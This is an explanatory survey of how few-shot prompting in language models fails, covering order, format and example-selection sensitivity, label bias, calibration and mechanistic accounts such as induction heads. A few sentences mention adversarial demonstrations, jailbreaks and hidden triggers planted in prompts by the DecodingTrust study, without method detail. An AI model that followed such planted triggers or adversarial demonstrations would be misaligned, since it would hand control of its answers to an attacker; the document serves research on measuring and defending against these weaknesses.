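# Reliability failures of in-context learning in large language models

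## Few-shot prompting and how its failures are tested

In-context learning, or few-shot prompting, means getting a language model to do a task by putting examples of the task in the prompt, without changing the model's weights (the numbers set by training). Each example, called a demonstration, pairs an input with its answer. The query, the new input that the model must answer, comes after the demonstrations. The method became widely known in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3, a base model, meaning one trained only to predict text. The paper that introduced it, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, compared few-shot prompts, typically with 10 to 100 demonstrations, against one-shot prompts, which have one demonstration, and zero-shot prompts, which have only an instruction. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

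Depending on their content, demonstrations can also lead a model to produce toxic text or invented facts, bias its predictions against a group of people, or let an attacker control its answer. Even when demonstrations are harmless and correct, changing only their order can change the answer. Researchers disagree about why, partly because they disagree about what demonstrations do.

### One prompt, step by step

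Here is a complete few-shot prompt for sentiment classification, the task of deciding whether a review is favourable:

```
Review: The plot dragged and the jokes fell flat.
Sentiment: negative

Review: A warm, funny film with a wonderful cast.
Sentiment: positive

Review: I would happily watch it again.
Sentiment:
```

The prompt has two demonstrations and one query, and it stops where the model has to supply a word. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a further component, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately. All these outputs simply add up. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing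 Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, break the final vector at the last token, here the colon after the third "Sentiment", into a sum of contributions:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{start}} + \sum_{\text{layers } l} \Big( m_l + \sum_{\text{heads } k} a_{l,k} \Big)$$

Here $x_{\text{start}}$ is the colon's vector at the input to the first layer, $a_{l,k}$ is what head $k$ of layer $l$ adds at that position, and $m_l$ is what the MLP of layer $l$ adds there.

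Attention runs only backwards, so the word "positive" in the second demonstration can take in information from the first demonstration, but "negative" in the first can't take in information from the second. The order of the examples therefore affects the computation from the start. The answer words seem to collect information from the text before them. *Label Words are Anchors* (2023) reports an experiment that blocked this flow of information into the answer words. Blocking it in the first five layers markedly changed the model's behaviour, while blocking it in the last five, or isolating random other words, had little effect. At the final colon, some heads attend mainly to the answer words in the demonstrations and others mainly to the query. Yang and colleagues measured both patterns in Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta.

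The last step turns the final vector into a score $z$ for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p(w) = e^{z_w} / \sum_v e^{z_v}$. Suppose "positive" gets 0.45, "negative" gets 0.15 and all other tokens share the remaining 0.40. A program that prints the most likely token prints "positive". An experimenter may instead compare only the permitted answer words, which gives "positive" 0.75 and "negative" 0.25. If "positive" also got about 0.75 for a blank review, the model would have a label bias, a tendency to favour some answer words regardless of the query. Calibration adjusts the probabilities of the answer words to remove that bias.

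### Three accounts of what demonstrations do

None of this arithmetic settles what the model gets out of the demonstrations. One view is that they identify a task the model already knows. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the coherence of ordinary documents: a biography keeps to names, nationalities and occupations, and a model that predicts text well has to infer such a hidden "concept" from the text so far. Given that Einstein was German and Gandhi was Indian, GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Formally, the prediction is an average over concepts $\theta$, each weighted by its probability given the prompt:

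$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(y \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\; d\theta$$

After $n$ demonstrations, a rival concept's weight relative to the true concept is $e^{n r_n}$ (times its prior probability), where $r_n$ is the average log-likelihood ratio between the two concepts. If $r_n$ is −0.5 and both concepts started with equal weight, eight demonstrations leave the rival with $e^{-4}$, or about 2%, of the true concept's weight. Xie and colleagues prove that the true concept dominates as the number of demonstrations grows without bound, provided the evidence inside each demonstration outweighs the error from the unnatural joins between them, such as "German" followed by "Mahatma Gandhi".

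The account predicts that demonstrations of a task absent from pretraining should not help, however many there are. In a synthetic test, small models trained on five concepts failed on prompts from five new ones, as predicted. The test is much harder to run with real training data, because nobody can easily check whether the data included a given task. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026), a theoretical paper, widens the claim to tasks that resemble or combine the pretraining tasks, which makes it more plausible and harder to refute.

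A rival view is that demonstrations teach the model a new mapping from inputs to answers. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call this task learning, and distinguish it from task recognition, in which the model identifies a task it already knows. If models do learn tasks this way, accuracy should climb with more demonstrations even when the mapping was absent from pretraining. Pan and colleagues found signs of both processes in GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT. Recognition alone gave non-trivial accuracy but did not improve with larger models or more demonstrations, while task learning appeared as models grew and improved with more demonstrations. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two processes compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition was associated with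 worse in-context learning.

On the third account, demonstrations supply text to copy. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes attention heads that complete the pattern [A][B] … [A] with [B]. This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head records at each position which token came just before. The later one, the induction head, attends to the position whose predecessor matches the current token and raises the probability of the token there. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it promotes "sat". In the review prompt, the current token is a colon, and earlier colons precede "negative" and "positive", so an induction head raises the probability of both words. If models copy, their outputs should follow the answers in the prompt, whether or not those answers are correct. Literal copying cannot produce "Polish", which appears in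 neither the Einstein example nor the Gandhi example. Olsson and colleagues propose a looser version in which heads match similar tokens as well as identical ones. That version might produce "Polish", but it is much harder to distinguish from task recognition.

### The five failures and the early test suites

The usual grouping of failures comes from Huang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Reliability*, a brief overview from February 2024 whose abstract lists toxicity, hallucination, disparity, adversarial vulnerability and inconsistency. For few-shot prompts they come to this:

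| Failure | What goes wrong | What researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | The model writes abusive or hateful text, or helps with a harmful request | How often outputs are toxic; the compliance rate, or share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing |
| Hallucination | The model presents a false or unsupported statement as fact | The share of answers that are false or unsupported |
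| Disparity | Predictions treat groups of people unequally | Gaps between groups in predictions and errors |
| Adversarial vulnerability | Someone alters or inserts a demonstration (an adversarial demonstration) to make the model answer wrongly | How often the attack succeeds, or how far accuracy falls |
| Inconsistency | The answer changes with details that should not matter | Order sensitivity, the variation in accuracy when the same demonstrations change places; selection sensitivity, the variation when different demonstrations fill the prompt under a fixed ordering rule |

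The fairness measures can be illustrated with the task of predicting who has a high income. Suppose the prompt has eight demonstrations about men, six of them high earners, and eight about women, two of them high earners. Base rate parity is the difference between the groups in the share of demonstrations with the favourable label, here 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50; zero means balance. Demographic parity difference is the difference between the rates at which the model predicts "high income" for men and for women. Equalized odds difference takes the true answers into account. It is the larger of the gaps between the groups in true-positive rate and in false-positive rate. A model that predicts every income correctly scores zero on equalized odds difference but still shows a demographic parity gap if the share of high earners differs between men and women.

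Huang and colleagues organise their overview around remedies (better prompts, debiasing, defences against attack, and detecting and correcting errors) and do not test what causes the failures. Much of the work they cite needs no demonstrations, including studies of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse) and tests for gender bias in BERT, an older language model. Their list is a sensible guide to what can go wrong, but whether demonstrations cause each failure has to be established separately.

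Two early suites measured several of these problems side by side. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), ran 30 models on 16 core scenarios with 7 kinds of metric, among them accuracy, robustness, fairness and toxicity, and filled 98 of the 112 combinations. Every model got the same five-shot prompts, so the main results compare models with each other and say little about what the demonstrations contributed. (HELM's "calibration" metric is also something else: how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.)

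*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight aspects of trustworthiness. It manipulated the demonstrations, planting misleading correlations and hidden triggers in some prompts and controlling the balance between demographic groups in others. The scores from both suites are now out of date because they describe models several generations old.

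### Telling causes apart

A single wrong answer is compatible with almost any cause. To narrow the field, an experimenter changes one thing and holds the rest fixed.

The crudest test is to remove the demonstrations. If a failure is just as common zero-shot, the demonstrations did not create it. If it is more common with them, they contributed, but the comparison does not separate the effects of their answers, wording, format and length. The same problem arises when demonstrations improve accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that poor zero-shot classification came mostly from a failure to settle on the permitted answer words. When they added the outputs of attention heads that favour those words to a zero-shot run, accuracy rose to the few-shot level. Much of the apparent learning may therefore be identifying which words count as answers. Demonstrations can also lower accuracy. In some of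 their synthetic settings, Xie and colleagues saw accuracy fall below the zero-shot level when they first added demonstrations, then recover as they added more. They suspect that the prompt's unfamiliar structure interferes.

Changing only the answers tests whether the model uses the mapping. Permuted labels consistently swap the class names, so that favourable reviews are labelled "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive". Task recognition predicts that the model will still give the ordinary answer, while task learning predicts the swapped one. Such prompts can lower accuracy, which shows that the prompt has overridden prior knowledge. The drop doesn't show whether the model inferred the new rule or copied the answer from a similar review. It also isn't clearly a malfunction, since a model that follows a consistent relabelling is doing what the prompt demonstrates. The opposite test changes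 only the inputs and keeps the mapping valid. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), this lowered accuracy substantially, so demonstrations with correct answers can still do harm.

Reordering the examples in a prompt keeps their content constant, so any difference in accuracy must come from position. Xie and colleagues tested ten sets of four synthetic examples in all 24 possible orders and found accuracy differences of 10–40% within a set. Their model was a small transformer trained on clean artificial data, so order sensitivity does not require a large model or messy web text. But reordering changes several things at once, including which answer comes last and which example is next to the query, and the spread in accuracy alone doesn't show which of them matters.

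To test for disparity, experimenters vary the group composition of the demonstrations. In DecodingTrust, Wang and colleagues controlled base rate parity in the few-shot prompts and, in a separate test, varied the number of balanced demonstrations. If the gap in predictions grows with the gap in the examples, the imbalance in the examples has affected the output. The experimenter also has to keep the overall share of favourable answers constant, or ordinary label bias could produce part of the effect. A gap that remains when the demonstrations are balanced must have some other source, such as the training data or real differences among the queries.

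Comparing a model at different stages of training can show when a behaviour appears. Researchers often compare a base model with a safety-trained model, which has been further trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Olsson and colleagues compared snapshots from within pretraining. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. That advantage jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the same period in which induction heads formed. Olsson and colleagues note, however, that the model might be learning to combine its layers in general at that point, which would produce both changes. Comparisons of base and safety-trained models are hard to interpret for a similar reason, because the extra training changes much more than refusals.

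Ablation, which means switching off or replacing a component, is the most direct test. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) zeroes the contribution of the 2% most induction-like heads in each layer, then does the same to an equal number of random heads to control for damage that losing any heads might cause. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on artificial token sequences, removing the induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while removing random heads had little effect. Without its induction heads, a 3-billion-parameter model performed much worse but stayed above chance. Such a result shows that a model depends on the component for that behaviour, but not how the component works or whether it would suffice on its own.

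Researchers dispute the role of induction heads in ordinary language tasks. Olsson and colleagues had ablation results only for small models. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ran ablations on 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters and compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs form a compact code for the task. Removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy. But when they kept the induction heads that also ranked high as function-vector heads, the loss in models above a billion parameters was no greater than from removing random heads. They attribute much of the earlier confusion to the choice of metric, because the 500th-token measure and few-shot accuracy depend on different heads.

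Besides accuracy, Yang and colleagues measured the share of outputs that fall within the set of permitted answers. Removing the heads that favour the answer words cut that share from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the heads that pick out the correct word lowered accuracy by about 30% and the share by only about 10%. Removing induction heads had much the same effect as removing the heads that favour the answer words. Accuracy fell heavily, mainly because the model stopped giving permitted answers. This suggests that copying supplies the list of possible answers and other heads choose among them. But the induction heads they removed included some that also rank high for recognising the answer words, an overlap of the kind Yin and Steinhardt warn about. The largest model in either study has 34 billion parameters, about a fifth of GPT-3's 175 billion.

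## Answers that change with the order, choice and format of examples

### Order and format in older models

The order effects that Xie and colleagues produced in a small synthetic model had already appeared in GPT-2 and GPT-3. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) put two favourable and two unfavourable film reviews in the prompt in all 24 possible orders. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy on new reviews, comparable to a model trained on the task, while others gave about 50%, no better than guessing.

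No order worked well for every model. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion version. When Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders by accuracy, the rankings for the 2.7-billion and 175-billion versions of GPT-3 had a correlation of 0.05, where 1 means identical rankings. The best of the six possible label patterns, such as two negatives followed by two positives, also varied by model. So there is no general rule like "end on a positive review", although each model may do better with certain patterns.

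Accuracy varied less in larger models on some tasks. On the film reviews, its standard deviation fell from 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 to 0.6 for the 175-billion-parameter version. But the largest model still had a standard deviation of 7.3 points when classifying sentences as subjective or objective. Because of the cost, that model was tested on only two sets of examples, in 12 orders each. Adding demonstrations raised GPT-2's average accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation.

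Under most of the bad orders, the model gave nearly every input the same label. *Calibrate Before Use* attributes this kind of instability to label bias, including a tendency to favour answers near the end of the prompt. When Lu and colleagues applied that paper's correction to GPT-2, accuracy rose a lot but still varied widely between orders, so label bias can't be the whole cause.

Formatting can matter just as much. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the examples and their order the same and changed only capital letters, spacing, separators such as colons, and the numbering of options. They sampled ten plausible formats for each of 53 tasks and measured the gap in accuracy between the best format and the worst. The median gap was 7.5 points, and the largest, with Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. In one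 task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. A wider search over 320 formats found a median gap of 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 and a maximum of 56. Larger models, more demonstrations and instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) did not remove the problem.

The effect of a prompt's format is mostly not predictable from its individual features, such as the use of a colon. Sclar and colleagues built chains of three formats, each differing from the last by one small change, and checked whether accuracy moved steadily in one direction along the chain. It did so in 32.4% of chains for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for other tasks, close to the 33.3% expected from random ordering. The separator between a field's name and its text had the clearest effect of any individual feature, but it produced strongly different accuracies in only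 22% of the tasks they analysed.

A simple classifier using LLaMA-2-7B's internal vector at the end of the prompt could identify which of ten formats the prompt used with at least 98% accuracy. Formats that were easier to distinguish also tended to have larger gaps in the model's accuracy, with correlations of 0.42 for one demonstration and 0.56 for five. This makes format a plausible cause of shifts in the output, but doesn't identify a cue that a user could avoid.

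Part of the effect comes from how experimenters score the answers. Sclar and colleagues found that 24% of single formatting changes moved accuracy by at least five points when the output had to begin with the right answer, but 11% did when they compared only the probabilities of the permitted answers. Some of the lost accuracy is therefore probably due to models failing to write a permitted answer, which Yang and colleagues also identified as a cause of poor zero-shot classification.

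Sensitivity to format also makes comparisons between models unreliable. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one format, changing the format put the trailing model ahead by at least two points about 14% of the time.

Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, found much smaller effects from the demonstrations. They tested 1,536 combinations of settings on LLaMA models and instruction-tuned versions of them, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The wording of the instruction attached to the query had by far the largest effect. The number of demonstrations, the mix of labels and the instructions accompanying the demonstrations had small but reliable effects. This is compatible with the results of Lu and colleagues, because Weber and colleagues drew new demonstrations at random instead of testing one fixed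 sequence, so the effects of particular orders would largely average out. They don't average out when an application uses one fixed prompt for every query, as real applications often do.

### Separating order from selection

Much of the work on better prompts has focused on choosing examples, on the assumption that their order matters less. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Order Matters*. A new set of examples normally comes in an arbitrary order, so changing the set also changes the order. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues gave every set a default order. For classification, they grouped the examples by label, then sorted the labels and the examples within each label alphabetically. For tasks with free-form answers, they sorted all the examples alphabetically. They then defined each ordering as a fixed rearrangement of the default, such as "swap the first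 and last examples", which they could apply to any set.

For each model and dataset they took 10 sets and 10 orderings and measured accuracy on 500 test questions for all 100 combinations. Let $s_i$ be the standard deviation of set $i$'s accuracies across the orderings, and let $t_j$ be the standard deviation of the accuracies that the different sets get in ordering $j$. With $M$ sets and $P$ orderings,

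$$\text{order sensitivity} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \cdots + s_M}{M}$$

$$\text{selection sensitivity} = \frac{t_1 + t_2 + \cdots + t_P}{P}$$

and the ratio $r$ is selection sensitivity divided by order sensitivity. Above 1, the choice of examples matters more; below 1, their order does.

Suppose there are two sets and three orderings, with these accuracies in percent:

| | Ordering 1 | Ordering 2 | Ordering 3 | Standard deviation |
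|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 80 | 84 | 88 | 4 |
| Set B | 82 | 86 | 90 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | |

Order sensitivity is the average of the right-hand column, 4. Selection sensitivity is the average of the bottom row, about 1.4, and the ratio is about 0.35. (These are sample standard deviations, which divide by one less than the number of values. Li and colleagues don't specify which form they used.)

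If set B's scores are reversed to 90, 86 and 82, order sensitivity is still 4 and each set keeps the same average, but selection sensitivity rises to about 4.2 and the ratio to 1.06. Both rise because the best ordering for A is now the worst for B, not because the sets differ more in quality. A ratio near 1 can therefore mean that sets and orders matter about equally, or that each set needs its own order. Chance variation on a 500-question test also affects both measures and pushes the ratio towards 1.

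Across all models and datasets, Li and colleagues found an average order sensitivity of 0.0197 and an average selection sensitivity of 0.0225 (about 2.0 and 2.3 percentage points), a difference of only about 14%. The ratio of selection to order sensitivity averaged 1.09 for classification but 1.46 for mathematics problems with free-form answers. The sensitivities are averages of standard deviations, so they look much smaller than the gaps between best and worst that Sclar and colleagues reported.

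| Model | Parameters | Order sensitivity | Selection sensitivity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.0223 | 0.0245 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 0.0119 | 0.0155 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3 | 1 billion | 0.0184 | 0.0200 | 1.09 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.0277 | 0.0393 | 1.42 |
| DeepSeek Distill | 1.5 billion | 0.0362 | 0.0364 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek Distill | 7 billion | 0.0287 | 0.0281 | 0.98 |
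| Gemma-3 | 27 billion | 0.0157 | 0.0262 | 1.67 |
| GPT-5-nano | undisclosed | 0.0234 | 0.0198 | 0.85 |

Larger models were generally more stable, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama was less stable than the 1-billion-parameter one. This was mostly because of DBPedia, a 14-way topic classification task on which the larger model's order sensitivity was 0.088. The ratio showed no consistent trend with model size.

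GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5, had the lowest ratio, which means that order mattered more than selection. In absolute terms, both DeepSeek models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama were more sensitive to order. GPT-5-nano's average also depends heavily on DBPedia and on AG News, a news classification task. On multiple-choice exam questions, its two sensitivities were nearly identical, at about 0.011 each. Because of cost, Li and colleagues did not test the full-size GPT-5 or any Claude model, so the size trend may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

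### Moving the whole block

Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, kept five demonstrations in a fixed order and moved the whole block to different positions in the prompt. Chat models usually receive a system prompt, which contains general instructions, followed by the user's message. The researchers placed the block at the start or end of the system prompt, at the start of the user's message, or at the end of that message, after the query. They tested ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

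On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the models averaged 33.6% zero-shot. With the demonstrations in any of the three places before the query they averaged about 69%, and with the demonstrations after the query, 45.2%. The three earlier positions did not differ significantly from one another, and all three were significantly better than the last. (The zero-shot score is not far above the 25% that guessing would give on four-option questions. Some of the gain from demonstrations is probably just that they show the model how to answer.)

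Individual predictions changed more than the averages suggest. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AG News, moving the block of examples changed up to 45.5% of the answers. The best position also varied by model and task, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 often did best with the block at the start of the user's message. Cobbina and Zhou give the largest swing in accuracy as 20 points in one part of their paper and 50 in another, so the MMLU averages are a safer guide to the size of the effect.

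The researchers suggest two explanations but tested neither. One is that each token can attend only to earlier text, which gives early text more influence over everything after it. The other is that instruction-tuning data usually has demonstrations in fixed places, so models may have learned to expect them there. The MMLU results are evidence against a general advantage for early text, because moving the demonstrations from the start of the prompt to just before the query made no significant difference.

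The results better fit a narrower version of this explanation. If the query comes first, the model processes it without information from the demonstrations, and only the tokens after the demonstrations can combine the two. But this order also puts a solved example, instead of the query, right before the answer. Putting the query both before and after the demonstrations would help separate these effects.

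The order of individual examples can affect a model's answers because the model processes text in one direction, but knowing the direction isn't enough to predict which order will work. The GPT models that Lu and colleagues tested all process text in the same direction, yet their best orders had almost nothing in common.

### Whether more demonstrations remove the problem

Longer context windows now allow prompts with hundreds of demonstrations, and with that many, the position of any single one appears to matter little for classification. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* that two earlier studies found order sensitivity falling as demonstrations were added, and their own experiments reproduced low variation on classification tasks.

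One study focuses on chain-of-thought prompting, in which each demonstration includes the intermediate reasoning as well as the answer. It used up to 128 such demonstrations, put each set in five random orders and measured the standard deviation of accuracy. On mathematics and detective-story questions, the variation grew with the number of demonstrations, both in Qwen2.5-14B, a standard model, and in Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

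A repeat with newly sampled demonstrations gave a less tidy result. These are the standard deviations in percentage points:

| Model and task | 16 examples | 32 examples | 64 examples | Largest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 (128 examples) |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 (128 examples) |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 (90 examples) |
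| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 (90 examples) |

Only Qwen2.5-14B shows steady growth. A standard deviation calculated from five orders is also uncertain by about a third either way, so most of the differences within a row are hard to distinguish from chance. There is good evidence that more demonstrations don't reliably remove order sensitivity in reasoning tasks, but weaker evidence that they increase it.

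Chung and colleagues think that worked solutions build on one another, as chapters in a textbook do, and that abrupt changes of topic disrupt this. To measure abruptness they used a separate model to turn each demonstration into a vector $e_i$, a point in a high-dimensional space where similar texts lie close together. An ordering is then a path through those points, and its curvature is the sum of the angles at which it turns:

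$$\theta_i = \arccos\frac{(e_i-e_{i-1})\cdot(e_{i+1}-e_i)}{\lVert e_i-e_{i-1}\rVert\,\lVert e_{i+1}-e_i\rVert}, \qquad \Theta = \sum_{i=2}^{n-1}\theta_i$$

The angle is zero when three points lie in a straight line and 180 degrees when the path doubles back. Across random orders of 128 mathematics demonstrations, curvature had a correlation of −0.547 with accuracy, so smoother orders tended to be more accurate.

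A smooth order also tends to put similar examples side by side, which alone might help. Chung and colleagues therefore built a second order from the same demonstrations that still favoured placing similar examples together but made the turns as sharp as possible. The smooth order did better in all 16 comparisons, which covered two mathematics tasks, two models and four prompt lengths. With 16 geometry demonstrations, GPT-5.2 scored 80.4% in the smooth order and 72.7% in the sharp one.

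This is fairly strong evidence that the sequence has an effect beyond clustering. But the results don't consistently support the claim that order matters more in longer prompts. The smooth order's lead fell from 7.7 points with 16 demonstrations to 0.6 with 128 for GPT-5.2 on geometry, and from 6.1 points to 0.9 for Qwen3-14B on number theory. It grew in the other two pairings of model and subject.

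The textbook comparison also assumes that models learn from the steps of each solution. Chung and colleagues tested this by keeping every question and answer but replacing all the reasoning with the reasoning from the first demonstration. This made little difference with 16 geometry demonstrations. With 128, it lowered Qwen3-14B's score from 73.1% to 70.6% and Qwen3-8B's from 67.0% to 65.8%, so the matching steps did contribute. But Qwen3-8B scored 57.6% with 16 demonstrations under both conditions, so it kept most of its improvement between 16 and 128 demonstrations even when nearly all the reasoning was irrelevant to the questions.

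### Do demonstrations help reasoning models?

In the same experiments, two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, improved consistently on mathematics when given more chain-of-thought demonstrations. Results for the standard models were erratic, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 sometimes got worse. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 16 to 128 raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry from 66.2% to 73.1% and shortened its reasoning by 24%.

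Other results were less favourable. GPT-5.2 scored about 76% on geometry with both 16 and 128 demonstrations in their original order, though it improved from 80.5% to 85.7% on the detective stories. Qwen3-14B fell from 76.0% to 72.7% on the same stories. These comparisons start at 16 demonstrations, so they show the effect of adding more but not whether a reasoning model does better with demonstrations than with none.

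Reasoning training does not seem to protect a model from order effects. Li and colleagues tested two small DeepSeek models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. These had the highest order sensitivities in the study, more than twice those of the Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes. The comparison is at best weak evidence, because the models differ in more than their reasoning training.

Choosing examples that resemble the query can also hurt performance. Chung and colleagues ranked candidate examples by how similar their questions were to the query. On a task of sorting bank customers' requests into 77 categories, the most similar examples worked better than the least similar ones. On mathematics and detective stories, they worked worse than both the least similar examples and an unselected set, for standard and reasoning models. Similar questions can need different methods. In one case, the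 query and the retrieved example were both about right-angled triangles, but the example's solution relied on the side ratio of a 30-60-90 triangle, which didn't help with a query about the perpendicular from the right angle to the longest side.

### Choosing an order and what it costs

The direct remedy is to try many orders on a development set, a collection of labelled examples kept apart from the test, and use the best one. Li and colleagues tried up to 128 random orders with 1,000 development examples. On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach over 98% of the accuracy of the order that scored best on the test itself. Free-form tasks needed 64 to 100 orders to pass 95%.

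The gain is usually smaller than those percentages suggest. With Qwen2.5-7B on DBPedia, the average order scored 77.4%, the chosen order 79.5% and the best possible order 80.0%, so a random order already averaged about 97% of the best score. The gain can be very large in an unstable case, such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which went from 32.6% to 63.7% on DBPedia. The chosen order did slightly worse than average in one case, Gemma 7B on the same dataset.

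The full search takes 128,000 model calls for one set of demonstrations. Li and colleagues found that results levelled off at about 250 development examples, but testing even 32 orders on that many examples would take 8,000 calls. The development examples also need labels, and Lu and colleagues object that a method which needs them is no longer really few-shot.

The best order also has to be found separately for each task. When Li and colleagues took the best order for MATH, a set of competition problems, and used it on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, average accuracy was 40.0%, the same as for a random order. GSM8K's own best order gave 43.9%. When they used GSM8K's best order on MATH, accuracy was 14.5%, compared with 14.8% for a random order and 18.8% for MATH's own best order.

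Lu and colleagues proposed a way to choose an order without extra labels. The model first writes some new inputs in the style of the demonstrations. The method then classifies these inputs under every order and calculates the entropy of the predicted labels,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the share of inputs that get label $v$. With two labels, an even split has an entropy of 0.69 and a 95–5 split has 0.20. Keeping the four orders with the highest entropy avoids those under which the model gives everything one label. This improved accuracy by 13% in relative terms, averaged over eleven tasks. The 0.8-billion GPT-2 rose from 74.5% to 84.8% on film reviews, while the largest GPT-3 stayed at 93.9%.

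High entropy is a sensible target only if the true classes are about equally common. For other cases, *In context Example Ordering Guided by Label Distributions* describes a variant that picks the order whose predictions on unlabelled examples best match a known label distribution.

These methods seem to help less with newer models. Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, compared several of them on Qwen2.5-7B, averaging over five classification tasks. Lu and colleagues' entropy method scored within about 0.2 points of a fixed order with 4, 8, 16 and 32 demonstrations. Methods that match label distributions scored between 0.4 points lower and 1.9 points higher than the fixed order.

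Batorski and Swoboda improve accuracy more with a guided search. Their program gives each demonstration a score $\theta$ and builds an order by repeatedly drawing from the remaining demonstrations with probability proportional to $e^{\theta}$. If two demonstrations remain, with scores $\log 3$ and 0, the one with the higher score is drawn next three times out of four. The program tests a batch of orders on labelled data, adjusts the scores to make the best ones more likely, and repeats. One version gained 2.4 to 3.2 points over the fixed order. With 32 demonstrations, accuracy rose from 79.2% to 86.8% on classifying text as subjective or objective, but only from 91.7% to 92.2% on film reviews. The method also works on mathematics, where there is no fixed list of labels, but like other searches it needs labelled data and repeated testing.

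For long reasoning prompts, arranging the demonstrations along a smooth path takes much less work. Finding the order takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor and needs no labels beyond the demonstrations themselves. The largest reported gain is 5.4 points, for GPT-5.2 on geometry with 64 demonstrations. With Qwen3-14B on number theory, where accuracy was already high, the gains were small and sometimes negative.

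Rewriting the demonstrations can help too. Llama-3.1-8B did better on geometry when the demonstrations used reasoning it had generated itself instead of the dataset's solutions, even though Chung and colleagues kept only attempts that ended in wrong answers. With 32 demonstrations, accuracy rose from 22.2% to 35.9%, and the standard deviation across orders fell from 8.1 points to 1.1. The stronger Qwen3-14B also became more accurate with its own reasoning, but its accuracy varied no less across orders.

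Formatting has no equivalent fix. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of accuracy over many formats instead of a single figure. Their search over 320 formats cost under $10 per task on average with GPT-3.5.

Another option is to remove order altogether. A 2024 paper titled *Order Matters* (about models that handle both images and text, and separate from Li and colleagues' 2024 study of the same title) describes a method by Zhang and colleagues that splits a prompt with $n$ demonstrations into $n$ parallel prompts with one each. This takes $n$ model runs per query, and a worked solution can no longer build on the one before it.

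## Bias towards certain labels and how it is corrected

When a few-shot classifier fails because its examples are in a bad order, it usually gives almost every input the same label. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao et al., 2021) traced this to three biases in GPT-3: towards the most frequent label in the prompt, towards the label nearest the query, and towards words that are common in ordinary text. The paper also proposed a correction that needs no labelled data, which can be used to check how much of the instability comes from label bias.

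### Three biases in GPT-3

To test how the labels in a prompt affect predictions, the researchers gave the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 four labeled film reviews as examples, varied the labels and their order, and measured how often the model answered "positive". Half the test reviews were positive, so a share far from 50% indicated bias. When the examples were unbalanced, the model heavily favored whichever label appeared more often, a tendency called majority-label bias.

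When a prompt contains two positive and two negative reviews, neither label has a majority, so only the order can matter. With the positive reviews first, the model strongly favoured "negative". This recency bias can outweigh a majority. Three positive reviews followed by one negative review produced nearly 90% negative predictions.

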